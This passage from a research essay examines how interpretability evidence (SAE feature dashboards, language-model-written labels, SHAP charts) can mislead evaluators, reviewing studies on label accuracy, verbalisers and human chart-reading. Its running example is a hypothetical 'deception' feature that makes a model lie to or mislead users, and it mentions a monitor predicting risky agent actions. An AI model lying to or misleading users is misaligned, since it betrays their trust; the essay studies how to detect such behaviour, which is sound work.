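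Switching features off can also mislead. If a researcher turns off only feature 4127, feature 2050 still makes the model lie, so 4127 seems to play no part. If the researcher turns off only 2050, the model still lies, so 4127 looks like the whole mechanism. To tell the three explanations apart, the researcher has to switch each feature off in turn or force each one on in turn. That is easy here because there are two features and the researcher knows which they are. In a large model, finding the interventions that distinguish between explanations is an unsolved problem.

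The examples on a page can create a similar ambiguity. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical unit that makes a translation model choose masculine words in Spanish. If every doctor in the test sentences is a man and every man is a doctor, the unit could represent either "doctor" or "male". Only the first would suggest that the model is biased about professions. Sentences about female doctors and men in other jobs would distinguish the two possibilities, but more sentences like the originals would not.

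### How strong each kind of evidence is

Lack of identifiability is a problem for some claims more than others. Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence for four kinds of claim about a feature, here in shortened form:

| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The description is right | Selected examples that activate the feature | The description predicts activation on new examples, positive and negative | The description also passes hard cases and separates the feature from similar ones |
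| The feature predicts an outcome | A correlation in the training data | Good predictions on new data, compared with a relevant baseline | Tests in other settings, a fair comparison and checks for confounding |
| The feature has a role in the mechanism | The feature is active at the same time as others, or behaviour changes without adequate controls | A targeted intervention has the predicted effect | Controlled changes in meaning, controls for reconstruction error and tests of other routes |
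| The feature can control a task | A few selected successes | Improvement over a baseline, with a check on other abilities | Comparison with matched alternatives, plus tests of robustness, side effects and persistence |

A basic dashboard provides mostly weak evidence by these standards. Its panels also overlap, because a language model often writes the label from the top examples. An evaluator who treats the label and the examples as separate evidence that a feature represents deception counts the same passages twice.

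Intervention results can raise the evidence for a claim about mechanism to "moderate", but the example with two features shows why that may not be enough. Forcing feature 4127 on makes the model mislead the user, as the first explanation predicts, but that explanation is wrong because it leaves out feature 2050. The survey's grades are also expert judgements, and nobody has measured how much more likely a "moderate" result is when a claim is true than when it is false.

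### Weak pictures and strong beliefs

Weak evidence misleads readers only if they overestimate it, which they can do without any prior belief about deceptive models. An evaluator who has never seen what the same method produces from a random baseline has little basis for judging how often convincing pictures appear by chance. The claim that an unbiased reader would also go wrong is therefore plausible, but only for readers who don't know how weak the pictures are as evidence.

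It would be a mistake to treat weak pictures and strong beliefs as competing explanations, because each makes the other more harmful. If the sceptic and the believer start at 0.20 and 0.80 and both apply Bayes' rule correctly, their conclusions depend on the panel's strength as follows:

| Likelihood ratio of the panel | Sceptic ends at | Believer ends at | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
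| 1.5 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.96 | almost 1 | 0.04 |

The less a panel helps distinguish between explanations, the more the reader's conclusion depends on their prior beliefs. With ordinary transcripts in the two-feature example, the choice between the three explanations depends entirely on those beliefs. Prior beliefs may also distort how people read a picture more when it is ambiguous. In the scatterplot experiments described earlier, changing the variable names altered people's descriptions more when the pattern was weaker.

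To find out whether the panels or the way evaluators read them is more at fault, researchers would need features whose effects they already know. They could then calculate how often the best possible reading of the panels is right and compare this with how often evaluators are right. Suppose half the features cause the behaviour in their label, so guessing is right 50% of the time, and the best possible reading is right 60% of the time. If evaluators are right 55% of the time, better reading could add at most five percentage points, while better panels might add much more. If the best possible reading were right 95% of the time and evaluators 65%, most of the fault would lie in how evaluators read the panels.

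If believers wrongly saw a cause and sceptics wrongly saw none in the same panels, their causal priors would be the likely reason, but if both groups made the same mistakes, the display or a shared misunderstanding of it would be a better explanation.

Nobody has these figures for dashboards. The random baselines come closest to measuring how much the displays can reveal, but they test whether a model or an SAE has learned something, not whether a feature causes a behaviour such as lying. Researchers also used language models, rather than people, to do the reading when they scored the labels. So there is good evidence that some displays are weak, but nobody has measured how much evaluators' beliefs add to the error.

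## Whether feature labels bring causal beliefs back in

The argument that features lack a shared meaning is strongest for unnamed features, but evaluators rarely work with those. Labels can bring causal beliefs back in only if they suggest more than the evidence behind them supports and evaluators reach different causal conclusions because of them. The first condition has good evidence, but no known experiment has directly tested the second.

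### How a label is made

Language models write most labels, because an SAE has too many features for people to name. In 2024 EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, described a typical procedure.

Researchers run the model on a large amount of text, record where the feature is active and choose ten to forty of those passages. They then highlight the tokens on which the feature was active and ask another language model to describe what these tokens share. In one set of examples the highlighted phrases were "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", so "idioms" would be a reasonable label. Finally, they score the label by how well a language model can use it to predict where the feature is active in new passages.

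EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 this way would cost about $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. At that price a website can label every feature it hosts, but people can check only a tiny share of the labels by hand.

The choice of passages affects the label. When EleutherAI used only the passages that activated a feature most strongly, the labels were too narrow and fitted weaker activations poorly. Sampling passages from the feature's whole activation range worked better.

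### What the scores leave untested

EleutherAI illustrates the possible errors with a feature that activates on "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" would be too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" would be too narrow. Researchers score labels in several ways, and each can miss some errors:

| Score | What the scoring model does with the label | What a good score leaves open |
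|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts how active the feature is at each token | Whether the label is too broad |
| Detection | Picks out the passages in which the feature is active | Whether the label fits the right words, and whether it excludes near misses |
| Fuzzing | Judges whether the highlighted tokens are the right ones | Whether the label also fits similar features |
| Generation | Writes new passages that should activate the feature | Whether the feature also responds to things the label omits |
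| Output score | Predicts how the output changes when researchers amplify the feature | When the feature is active, and whether the unedited model relies on it |

Detection usually compares activating passages with random ones, which makes the task easy. If the invented feature 4127 responded to any request for money, "deception" would still look like an accurate label when the random passages were recipes and football reports.

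A label could also pass every test except the output score without describing how the feature affects the model's output. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, describe the usual approach to scoring as "entirely correlational". EleutherAI found a feature in a small model that activated on unrelated function words and punctuation, so its examples suggested no label. But it clearly promoted words such as "she" and "her" in the output. EleutherAI warns that features with an obvious trigger may also have important effects that the labelling model cannot detect.

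The word "causal" can hide this gap. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses generated text to assess "causal validity", but the cause there is the text and the effect is the feature's activation. An evaluator who wants to know whether feature 4127 makes a model lie needs to know what happens after the feature becomes active.

Their results suggest that a better description of a feature's trigger does little to improve the description of its effect. They compared Neuronpedia's default labels, written by OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini, with labels written by the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.5. With Sonnet's labels, the generation score for one layer of Gemma 2 9B rose from 21% to 40%, but the output score rose only from 62.7% to 63.3%. For a layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the generation score rose from 34% to 56% and the output score from 69% to 72%.

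Researchers often check a feature's label by steering, which means amplifying or suppressing the feature to see its effect. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) point out that much depends on this check, because labels are based entirely on activations. They reproduced basic steering in Llama 3.1, but the results depended heavily on the layer, the strength of the edit and the context. They also had trouble distinguishing features with similar themes. A single successful steering demonstration is therefore limited support for a label, particularly if the researcher tried several strengths before finding one that worked.

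### Labels that miss what a feature responds to

GPT-5 labelled one feature in Llama 3.1 8B "third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in '-s.'" He et al. tested this label with a sentence about an analyst who "checks" figures, "signs" a report and "sends" it on, and the feature's activation was zero. Their own method labelled the feature as film titles that include the word "Hates". A sentence listing invented films such as *She Hates Paris* produced an activation of 12.44.

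GPT-5's label was true of "hates", which is a third-person singular verb ending in "-s", but it was much too general. A labeller who sees a handful of examples has to decide which of their many shared properties matters, and GPT-5 chose a grammatical category. The label "deception" could also be too general if feature 4127 responds only to emails that promise an inheritance.

In another case, Neuronpedia's default label for a feature was about coding and web development. A sentence about an HTML button did not activate the feature, but one about the programming language Dart activated it strongly.

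These examples come from the developers of a competing method and use one test sentence per label, so they show that labels can be wrong but not how often. Across six layers in three models, the average generation score ranged from 16% to 38% for Neuronpedia's default labels and from 27% to 58% for He's method. Some failures may be due to the model that wrote the test passages. Even so, a new passage that matches a label cannot be relied on to activate the feature.

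The highest activation Neuronpedia had recorded for the "Hates" feature was 2.97, less than a quarter of the value that the film titles produced. Unless the two numbers are on different scales, the sample behind the page had missed the inputs that activate the feature most.

Researchers knew about this problem before SAEs became common. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most strongly activated single neurons in BERT. One neuron seemed to have a simple meaning in each dataset, but the meaning changed between datasets. On average, annotators found about 2.5 patterns per neuron. They also found patterns for random directions and in random sets of sentences, and some annotators saw patterns much more readily than others. Bolukbasi's team attributed the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's representations and partly to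 the datasets, each of which covers only a narrow range of English sentences.

That result concerns neurons in one model, and later researchers have tried to avoid the problem. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons that predict a particular next word should behave more consistently, and that consistent behaviour is more meaningful when the texts are varied. It concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one kind of text. SAE features do not always have a single stable meaning either. When Paulo and Belrose mixed four of a feature's strongest examples with one of its weakest, Llama 3.1 70B picked out the weak one 51% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. If every feature stood for one thing that was either present or absent, strong and weak examples should have been hard to tell apart.

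### One label on many features

Even an accurate label may not identify a particular feature. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features that human experts had labelled in two language models. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82% of the features shared a label with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" appeared on 101 features across 18 layers.

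McCann measures how much a label narrows down the choice of feature:

information from the label = log₂ N − average of log₂ (number of features that share the label)

There are N = 722 features in total, so identifying one takes about 9.5 bits. The labels provide about 6.65. The remaining 2.85 bits are equivalent to being unsure which of roughly seven features is the right one, since 2 to the power 2.85 is about 7.2.

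Ordinary scores cannot reveal this problem. If two features are active on exactly the same test passages and have the same label, the label gets the same score for both, even if the features have opposite effects on the output. In practice the passages usually overlap only partly, but a high score still does not show that the label fits only one feature.

The 82% figure is probably high for dashboards in general, because the most common labels in this collection are about grammar and many are about singular and plural forms. The experts often knew that their labels were incomplete. Of the 70 features with an additional note, 39 had words such as "mostly" or "sometimes" in the note. A dashboard that shows only the short label leaves out these qualifications.

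If feature 4127 shared its label with other features, a claim about mechanism that used the label would be ambiguous. "The model uses its deception feature to mislead users" could refer to any feature labelled "deception". An evaluator might see one of these features active in a transcript, read about a steering experiment on another, and treat both as evidence for a single mechanism.

Labels still contain information. In the GPT-2 study described earlier, Gerasimov and colleagues counted words only in labels with high detection scores. "Substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for features that rarely recurred between training runs and 11% of those for stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32% respectively. The labeller did not need to know which features were stable to describe the two groups differently, so the wording reflects something real about what activates them.

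### Language models as labellers

A language model's own knowledge and tendencies can affect the feature labels it writes. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, studied a related technique in which one model, the verbaliser, receives a target model's activations and answers questions about them in words. They asked whether the answers contain privileged information, meaning information about the target model that its input text does not already reveal.

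They tested two methods on questions such as which currency a country uses or which sport an athlete plays. One method, LIT, trains the verbaliser for the task and gives it a whole layer of activations. The other, Patchscopes, needs no such training and uses the activation at one token. As a control, they gave the same kind of model the original text and the question, but no activations.

The control did at least as well on average. With Llama 3.1 8B, it answered 64% of questions correctly, compared with 64% for LIT and 38% for Patchscopes. With Ministral 8B, it scored 68%, compared with 61% for LIT and 27% for Patchscopes. Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations. Answers based on the reconstructed text were about as accurate as LIT's on most tasks. The verbalisers may therefore have extracted what the text was about from the activations,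 then answered from their own knowledge.

To separate the two models' knowledge, Li's team trained the target on facts about invented people. In the first version, the facts fitted what someone might guess from each person's name, and LIT named the right country 72% of the time. The team then shuffled the facts so they no longer fitted the names, and LIT's accuracy fell to 3%. Its answers matched the original facts better than the ones the target had learned. In a third version, with made-up names and made-up facts, both methods scored zero on every question, although the target had learned the facts.

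The team also tried the reverse, training the verbaliser on invented facts that were absent from the target. A verbaliser that reported only information from the target should have failed. Yet LIT's answers matched the invented facts 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question, and Patchscopes' did so 24% to 50% of the time. Some of these matches may be lucky guesses, because each question had few possible answers. But the average scores, about 27% for LIT and 37% for Patchscopes, were no lower than the 24% and 35% in a similar test where the target did contain the facts. The two tests were not perfectly matched, but there is no sign that having the facts in the target helped.

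This could easily mislead a safety evaluator. Suppose a verbaliser reads activations from a suspicious transcript and generates the description "the model is planning to mislead the user". The activations may contain enough of the transcript for the verbaliser to infer this from the text, and the evaluator would then mistake that inference for evidence from inside the model. Li's team tested only two methods, on models with about 8 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to Anthropic's technique for turning activations into sentences.

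A feature labeller, by contrast, usually reads highlighted passages rather than receiving activations directly. It still has to use its own knowledge to decide what the passages have in common, and different models reach different answers. By He's measure, in a sample of 2,000 features, Neuronpedia's default labels were similar for dissimilar features 15.9% of the time, compared with 6.7% for Claude's.

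The method in He's paper reduces the labeller's influence by training it on feedback from the target model. The labeller learns to prefer labels that lead to passages that activate the feature over plausible labels that do not. This corrects errors about what triggers a feature, but it would not correct a tendency to choose words that suggest a cause of bad behaviour, provided those words also describe the trigger. Nobody appears to have measured whether language models have this tendency.

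### How far people agree on what a feature means

If people agreed closely about features without seeing a label, the label would add little. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) ran a small study with an SAE trained on an image model's representations of bird photographs. They showed people five images that strongly activated a feature, with scores on each part, and asked what the feature responded to. The participants then predicted low, medium or high activation for each of the 16 parts of ten new images.

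Most people in the study recognised that one of the two features responded to branches and the other to water, but they predicted the activations much less consistently. The average correlation between a person's predictions and the real values was 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, with standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.31. People can therefore agree on a feature's name but have different ideas of when it will be active.

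Chiaburu and colleagues analysed only 16 of their 21 participants, excluding those whose descriptions were missing or very vague for both features. An answer like "I don't know" is evidence that the meaning is not shared, so these exclusions probably make agreement look higher than it was. Branches and water are also easy to see in a photograph, so agreement about a feature for deception would probably be lower.

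Some of the descriptions use causal language. One participant wrote that "the activation is caused by detection of tree branches", and another that the model "pays most attention to the water", though they had seen only pictures with scores. Participants were asked what the feature was responding to, which encourages this kind of answer, and they were explaining the activation rather than its effect on the model. Still, their wording shows how easily people describe an association with a feature as something the model does.

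Researchers can also test people's understanding of a feature without using a description. Paulo and Belrose showed people five short passages, four that activated a feature and one that did not, and asked them to find the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Across 56 features in a small language model, people were right 65% of the time, and 78% of the time for the strongest activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on about one in seven.

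Two people's scores on 40 features correlated at 0.87. That is high, but each person saw only three to five sets of passages per feature, and Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves, so the result may not hold for people with less experience of SAEs. People can also agree about which features are easy to recognise without agreeing about what they mean. Two people could both find the odd passage every time while one thinks the remaining passages are about lying and the other thinks they are about money.

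This test removes the labeller's choice of words from the score, but readers can still supply their own. Chiaburu's participants came up with "branches" and "water" without any label. An evaluator who sees ten examples of swindles on feature 4127's page may think "deception" even if the word isn't there.

### From a label to a causal judgement

Some labels are causal claims. The human experts in McCann's collection wrote "promotes singular verbs" on 25 features and "promotes plural verbs" on another 18. These labels describe an effect on the output, while "plural nouns" describes what activates a feature. "Deception" could describe either, so an evaluator may mistake a description of what activates the feature for a description of its effect.

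The agent monitor that Tatsat and Shater built at Barclays shows how labels can support a broader interpretation. Part of the monitor predicts how risky an agent's next action is. Tatsat and Shater report that the strongest features for this task relate to passwords, accounts and authentication, and suggest that the monitor is detecting cues about an action's consequences. This description fits all five features they list for the Gemma model, but only one of the five for GPT-OSS. The other four have labels such as "motivation / overcoming challenges" and "coordinates, measurements, data".

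A simpler explanation is that Tatsat and Shater had classed authentication as high-risk when they prepared the data, so a feature that responds to passwords would help predict risk even if the model represented nothing about consequences. They may have had other reasons for their interpretation, and the paper doesn't show that the labels caused it, but a list of feature numbers would not have suggested the interpretation.

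*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, describes how such readings could reinforce themselves. People read too much into a feature's label, weak tests let them make strong claims, and those claims influence which data they use to train the next SAE. This could plausibly explain how a causal belief persists in a field, but the paper links known failures into a loop without measuring whether the loop occurs.

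To show that labels change causal judgements, an experimenter would have to give people the same feature page with different labels and compare their conclusions about cause. Researchers have swapped variable names in other explanation charts, but no known experiment has done this with feature labels. Evaluators might ignore the label once they have read the examples, or trust it less because they know a language model wrote it. If so, a wrong label would waste their time without changing what they believe about the model's behaviour. But in the scatterplot experiments, new names alone changed people's causal language, which gives some reason to expect a larger effect.

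## What practitioners do when they read explanation charts

In a 2020 survey, data scientists judged a model from attribution charts on which the researchers had rearranged the variable names. That survey and several later studies come closest to direct evidence of how people read pictures of an AI model's reasoning. Nearly all used charts with familiar variable names such as age and education. In the only study that used SAE features, a language model did the reading instead of people.

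### What a SHAP chart shows

Most of these studies used SHAP, a method that divides the credit for a prediction among the model's inputs. It starts from the model's average prediction and scores how far each input moved this particular prediction up or down. The effect of one input can depend on the others, so SHAP averages it over every order in which the inputs could be added. The scores then add up to the prediction:

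prediction = average prediction + score for age + score for education + …

Suppose a model's average predicted chance of earning a high income is 0.24, and its prediction for one person is 0.60. The SHAP scores for that person's inputs must add up to the difference, 0.36. Some SHAP charts show one person's scores, and others show the average size of each input's score across many people.

The scores describe how the model treats its inputs. They do not show that education raises incomes, and they do not directly show what the model would predict for the same person with more education.

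These charts concern a model's inputs, such as age and education, which readers already understand. The features inside a model have no such shared meaning, so studies of these charts cannot test whether the comparison with ordinary charts fails for model internals. Still, a SHAP chart, like a dashboard, attaches a familiar word to a number that many readers do not understand.

### Data scientists and the rearranged names

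For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists examine a model that used 1994 US census records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. Five worked with SHAP and six with charts of a generalised additive model, which is simple enough for its charts to show exactly how it works.

The task contained six problems of the kind data scientists meet at work. For example, the team had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, which produced a spike in the age chart. Participants found 2.5 of the six problems on average, although the team gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Ten people doubted that a model trained on 1994 data would work today. Only four noticed something odd about the spike, and only one noticed that the data listed the same type of employer under three names. Even so,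 participants rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

One participant said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." This participant offered no reason for the spike, whereas people in the scatterplot interviews described earlier gave one when they rationalised a surprising pattern. Another participant ran extra tests on the data, found that the results agreed with SHAP about age, and concluded that all was well. But the tests used the same altered ages, so the agreement was no reassurance.

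Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw the normal charts. The rest saw charts with the input names rearranged, so that the inputs that mattered least to the model appeared to matter most. The two groups did not differ significantly in their confidence that the explanations were reasonable, but people who saw the rearranged names were less confident that the model was reasonable. The groups also did not differ significantly in how ready they thought the model was for use, and about two-thirds of all participants rated it favourably.

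This result is some evidence that prior beliefs help people catch errors. Each participant saw only one version of the charts, with nothing to show that the names were wrong. Participants probably lost confidence in the model because the charts contradicted their ideas about what predicts income.

The results also support the view that beliefs distort how people read the charts. Both groups had the same model and only the charts were false, yet people doubted the model rather than the charts. Some used their knowledge of the world to make sense of what they saw. One person with rearranged charts listed a college education, full-time work, marriage and being white as signs of a high income, and said this "makes actual sense". Another, who had the normal charts, said widowed people earn more because they are more likely to inherit assets.

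The survey results cannot show which view is right. Under the definition used earlier, a belief distorts a reading only if it changes how strong the evidence looks, and the team did not ask participants beforehand what they believed about income. It is also reasonable to lose confidence in a model that seems to rely on odd inputs, provided the chart is accurate. The participants erred by giving too little weight to the possibility that the chart was inaccurate.

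An evaluator who finds a feature page strange has even more possible explanations to consider, because the fault could be in the model, the SAE or the label. Their background knowledge may help them notice that something is wrong but not locate the fault. They would also need to understand the numbers, but only 5.6% of participants could accurately describe the score axis on charts of a single prediction, and more than half did not understand it at all.

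### Over-trust and belief-driven misreading

The person who accepted the spike at 38 had no theory about why that age should matter. They trusted the chart because it was there. This is plain over-trust, and it needs a different explanation from a misreading driven by a causal prior. The two produce the same behaviour when a chart fits what the reader expects, but they can be told apart in other cases:

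| What the reader sees | Plain over-trust | Belief-driven misreading |
|---|---|---|
| A result that fits their belief | Accepts it | Accepts it |
| A result that conflicts with their belief | Accepts it | Doubts it or explains it away |
| Extra panels with no bearing on the question | Trusts the model more | Changes little, unless a panel seems to support the belief |

The clearest evidence of over-trust comes from the last of these cases. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam. It predicted that every Black man would fail and that everyone else would pass. Its accuracy was 93.7%, lower than the 94.8% it would have scored by predicting that everyone would pass.

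The team recruited 83 people online and showed them the same eight candidates and the same predictions. One group saw each candidate's profile, the prediction and a note about who had made the model. A second group also saw statistics about the model's accuracy. A third saw all of this plus histograms of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates. Everything on the screen was true, but the additions were no help in judging whether the model was fair.

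People who saw all the panels agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. When they made a wrong prediction, they were also more likely to have followed the model. Their average trust score was 25.3, against 16.8 for those who saw the fewest panels. In that group, 12 of 28 people mentioned possible unfairness by race or gender, and Correll and colleagues report that fewer did so in the other groups. The groups' ratings differed significantly on racial fairness, but not on gender, overall bias or ethics.

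Causal priors are unlikely to explain the difference in trust, because the team assigned people to groups at random and varied only the number of panels. But prior beliefs may have affected what participants thought the model was doing. One law student called the model unfair because grades, admission test scores and school rankings are imperfect predictors of who will pass. The student was right to object, but the model used none of these. The student had assumed that it used factors that seem likely to affect an exam result. No participant fully identified what it did use.

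Haste may also cause errors. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) ran a preregistered experiment in which 119 machine learning practitioners answered questions about a model that predicted which passengers survived the sinking of the Titanic. Some had only the usual tools for analysing data and models, others also had static explanation charts, and a third group had interactive dashboards from Microsoft or Google. People with the static charts spent a fifth as much time on the task as those without, and their answers were 17% less accurate. The interactive dashboards also led to inaccurate answers, and took more mental effort.

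Kaur and colleagues argue that people settled for an answer that seemed good enough. They give the example of a 37-year-old first-class passenger whom the model predicts will survive. Cutting the fare from $52.55 to $10 would reverse that prediction. Raising the passenger's age to 70 would not reverse it for someone in first class, although that answer sounds right because older people were less likely to survive.

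In this example, the tempting answer comes from a causal belief that is true in general but wrong for this passenger. People without the charts presumably shared the belief, but they took longer and did better. So charts may give causal beliefs more influence by making readers feel they can stop checking. But the experiment did not measure anyone's beliefs, and carelessness alone could produce the same results.

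### Reading more into a chart than it shows

Lay readers often draw conclusions that a chart cannot support, even when they understand what it does show. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* with 200 people in the UK, 79% of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. They saw explanations of models that predicted the risk of a disease. The models were simple enough for every explanation to be exactly right, so inaccurate charts could not have caused any misreading.

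Each person saw four kinds of explanation and judged two statements about each. The explanation gave enough information to judge the first statement but not the second, so the correct answer to the second was "cannot infer from the explanation". For example, one bar chart showed how much each medical measurement affected the model's predictions overall, but not whether a higher value raised or lowered the predicted risk.

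The charts people understood best were also the ones they over-interpreted most. On statements that could be judged from the explanation, 85% were right with a map of how the prediction changes with two measurements, 68% with the bar chart, 53% with a sentence describing a change that would alter the result, and 50% with a diagram or equation of the whole model. On statements that could not be judged from the explanation, people did best with the sentence, but only 39% were right. With the bar chart and the model itself, people who wrongly thought they could judge such a statement were more confident than those who recognised that they could not.

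Xuan and colleagues suggest confirmation bias as a possible reason, but they did not record what participants believed. One statement was that increasing a person's body mass index and insulin would increase the predicted risk of diabetes. Many people would call that true from general knowledge without looking at the chart. Others may have assumed that the chart must contain the answer. Only the first error would come from a causal prior, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

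Interviews give a better view of the reasoning. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about a model that scored an application for a higher credit card limit. The participants saw a SHAP chart, a list of the smallest changes that would produce a better score, and curves showing how the score would change as one input varied and the others stayed the same.

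All nine participants used the curves to rank the inputs by importance, typically by picking the steepest. A steep curve shows that changing an input would affect the score, but not how much the applicant's current value contributed to it. The SHAP chart showed that contribution. The researchers then put all three charts on one dashboard, which contained all the information participants needed to correct themselves.

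The extra charts reinforced some mistakes and left others uncorrected. One participant had ranked the inputs from the curves and took the SHAP chart as confirmation that this method was valid. Another had concluded from a curve that the number of loans had improved the applicant's score. When the list of suggested changes did not include taking out more loans, they treated this as further support. A third could not make sense of the SHAP chart and went on using the curves.

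Participants accepted the charts that seemed to agree with their beliefs and dismissed the one that didn't, as expected if beliefs drive misreading. But they had formed those beliefs a few minutes earlier from another chart, so the beliefs were not causal priors. The label on a feature page could have the same effect. An evaluator who has already accepted that feature 4127 means "deception" might read the histogram and the list of output words as confirming it, even where those panels have little to do with deception.

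Nine interviews are too few to show how common this is, but an online experiment with 316 people suggests that the underlying error is widespread. Xuan and colleagues gave some participants a chart with only a brief description. With the SHAP chart, these participants correctly answered 67.6% of the questions that could be answered from it, but recognised only 28.7% of the unanswerable questions as unanswerable. With the curves, they recognised 16.4%.

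### Whether expertise protects

Evaluators of AI models are specialists, so these results matter less if experience prevents the errors. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison in *From Curiosity to Caution*. They watched 12 data science experts and 11 novices explore the Titanic data with SHAP charts and then answer ten questions about them. The novices got 80.9% right and the experts 74.2%, and both groups were about equally confident.

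The experts tended to arrive with hypotheses and used SHAP to check them. They skimmed the charts that looked familiar. One said, "once I look at explanations I try to justify it against my intuition". Some felt they understood enough after a first look and stopped consulting the charts. Novices studied each chart closely and mostly took it as true.

Both habits led to mistakes. Several experts blamed SHAP for oddities that came from the data or the model, and only two correctly separated the sources. People in the 2020 survey had made the opposite error, blaming the model for false charts. One novice remembered a SHAP chart as showing that men were more likely than women to survive the Titanic, and judged that a later prediction agreed with it. Women survived at much higher rates, so a little background knowledge would have exposed the mistake.

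The difference in scores is too uncertain to show which group reads charts better. The standard deviations were 17.3 points for the experts and 16.4 for the novices, which gives the difference between the two averages a standard error of:

√(17.3² ÷ 12 + 16.4² ÷ 11) ≈ 7.0 points

The novices did 6.7 points better than the experts in the sample, but the groups were so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from the experts being about 8 points better to the novices being about 21 points better. A study would need roughly 100 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a gap of this size.

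The study has limitations that a larger sample would not fix. The "experts" had scored at least 67% on an AI literacy test, and nobody in either group was older than 30. Reading the SHAP output closely helped with most of the questions, and the novices spent their time doing that. Naqvi and colleagues did not falsify any charts, so the participants' scores do not show whether an expert's caution would help against a misleading one.

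Results from the other studies are mixed. In the 2020 survey, people who had more experience with machine learning read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. But the correlation between experience and confidence in the model was only −0.27, so experience accounted for about 7% of the variation in confidence. One participant with four years' experience still saw no red flags in the rearranged charts, while another with only two months' experience worried about the spike in age. In the 2024 experiment, there was no sign that experience with machine learning or with explanation tools prevented errors. The more accurate participants tended to be less confident and more sceptical.

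Expertise may both help and hinder people reading these charts. People who know the method are better at reading the axes, but they also bring more hypotheses and may look less closely once the chart seems to fit. If so, the benefit of expertise would depend on how good those hypotheses are. Data scientists have plenty of experience with how age and income are related, but researchers who study SAE features have few confirmed cases to teach them what a deception feature does. None of these studies tested such researchers on feature pages.

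### Reading SAE features in an audit

One experiment did use SAE features. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, compared what readers gained from an explanation with the most anyone could have gained from it. They trained one small language model on toxic online comments and another on non-toxic ones. In each test, a reader saw a piece of text, a continuation written by one of the models, and descriptions of one to five SAE features. The reader then judged whether that model had been trained on toxic comments.

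The best possible reader is a calculation, not a person. It knows how often each kind of evidence occurs with each model and always picks the likelier answer. The value of the evidence is then:

value = best accuracy with the evidence − best accuracy without it

By this measure, three features supplied about 96% of the value available from all the evidence, and a fourth and fifth added almost nothing.

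The actual readers gained much less. Compared with seeing only the text and its continuation, the features improved their accuracy as follows:

| Features shown | Gain in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.03 to 0.05 |

Guo and colleagues used Qwen3-14B, a fairly small language model, to simulate human decisions, and they conclude that these simulated readers were failing to extract much of the information in the features. The same model had written the feature descriptions. The result is direct evidence about a language model acting as an evaluator, and it is unknown whether people would do better or worse.

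The team's estimate of the best possible score is also uncertain. The theory behind it assumes that an explanation is computed entirely from the text and the output, which the reader can see. But activations also depend on the model that produced them, so SAE features could contain information that the text does not. In that case, the best possible score might be higher than estimated, and the readers' shortfall larger.

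The wording of the question may explain part of the shortfall. The instructions asked Qwen whether the model was "toxic/harmful", but the correct answer depended on the model's training data. The team also assigned the test texts to the two models at random, so an insult in a text did not indicate which model was processing it. A feature described as "insults" might be active only because of the text, and a reader who took it as a sign of a toxic model would be attributing a property of the text to the model. An evaluator would make the same mistake by treating feature 4127 as evidence of lying when the model was only processing a text about a swindle. The published results do not show whether Qwen made this error or had any prior belief about toxic models.

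The paper's reanalysis of an earlier experiment shows why a random baseline would have been useful here. In that experiment, real people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI model. Highlighting the words that mattered most to the model raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the confidence intervals overlap. Much of the benefit may therefore have depended little on which words were highlighted. The SAE audit had no version with randomly chosen features, so it is unclear how much of Qwen's four-point gain came from what the features described.

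## Which safeguards work and which experiment would decide the question

The random highlights in the hotel-review experiment showed how much readers could gain from highlights that carried no information. Other safeguards make readers commit themselves early, hide part of the visualisation or add something to compare it with. Most of the evidence for these safeguards comes from studies of ordinary charts, and only some of them have a counterpart in research on model internals.

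### Stating an expectation before seeing the data

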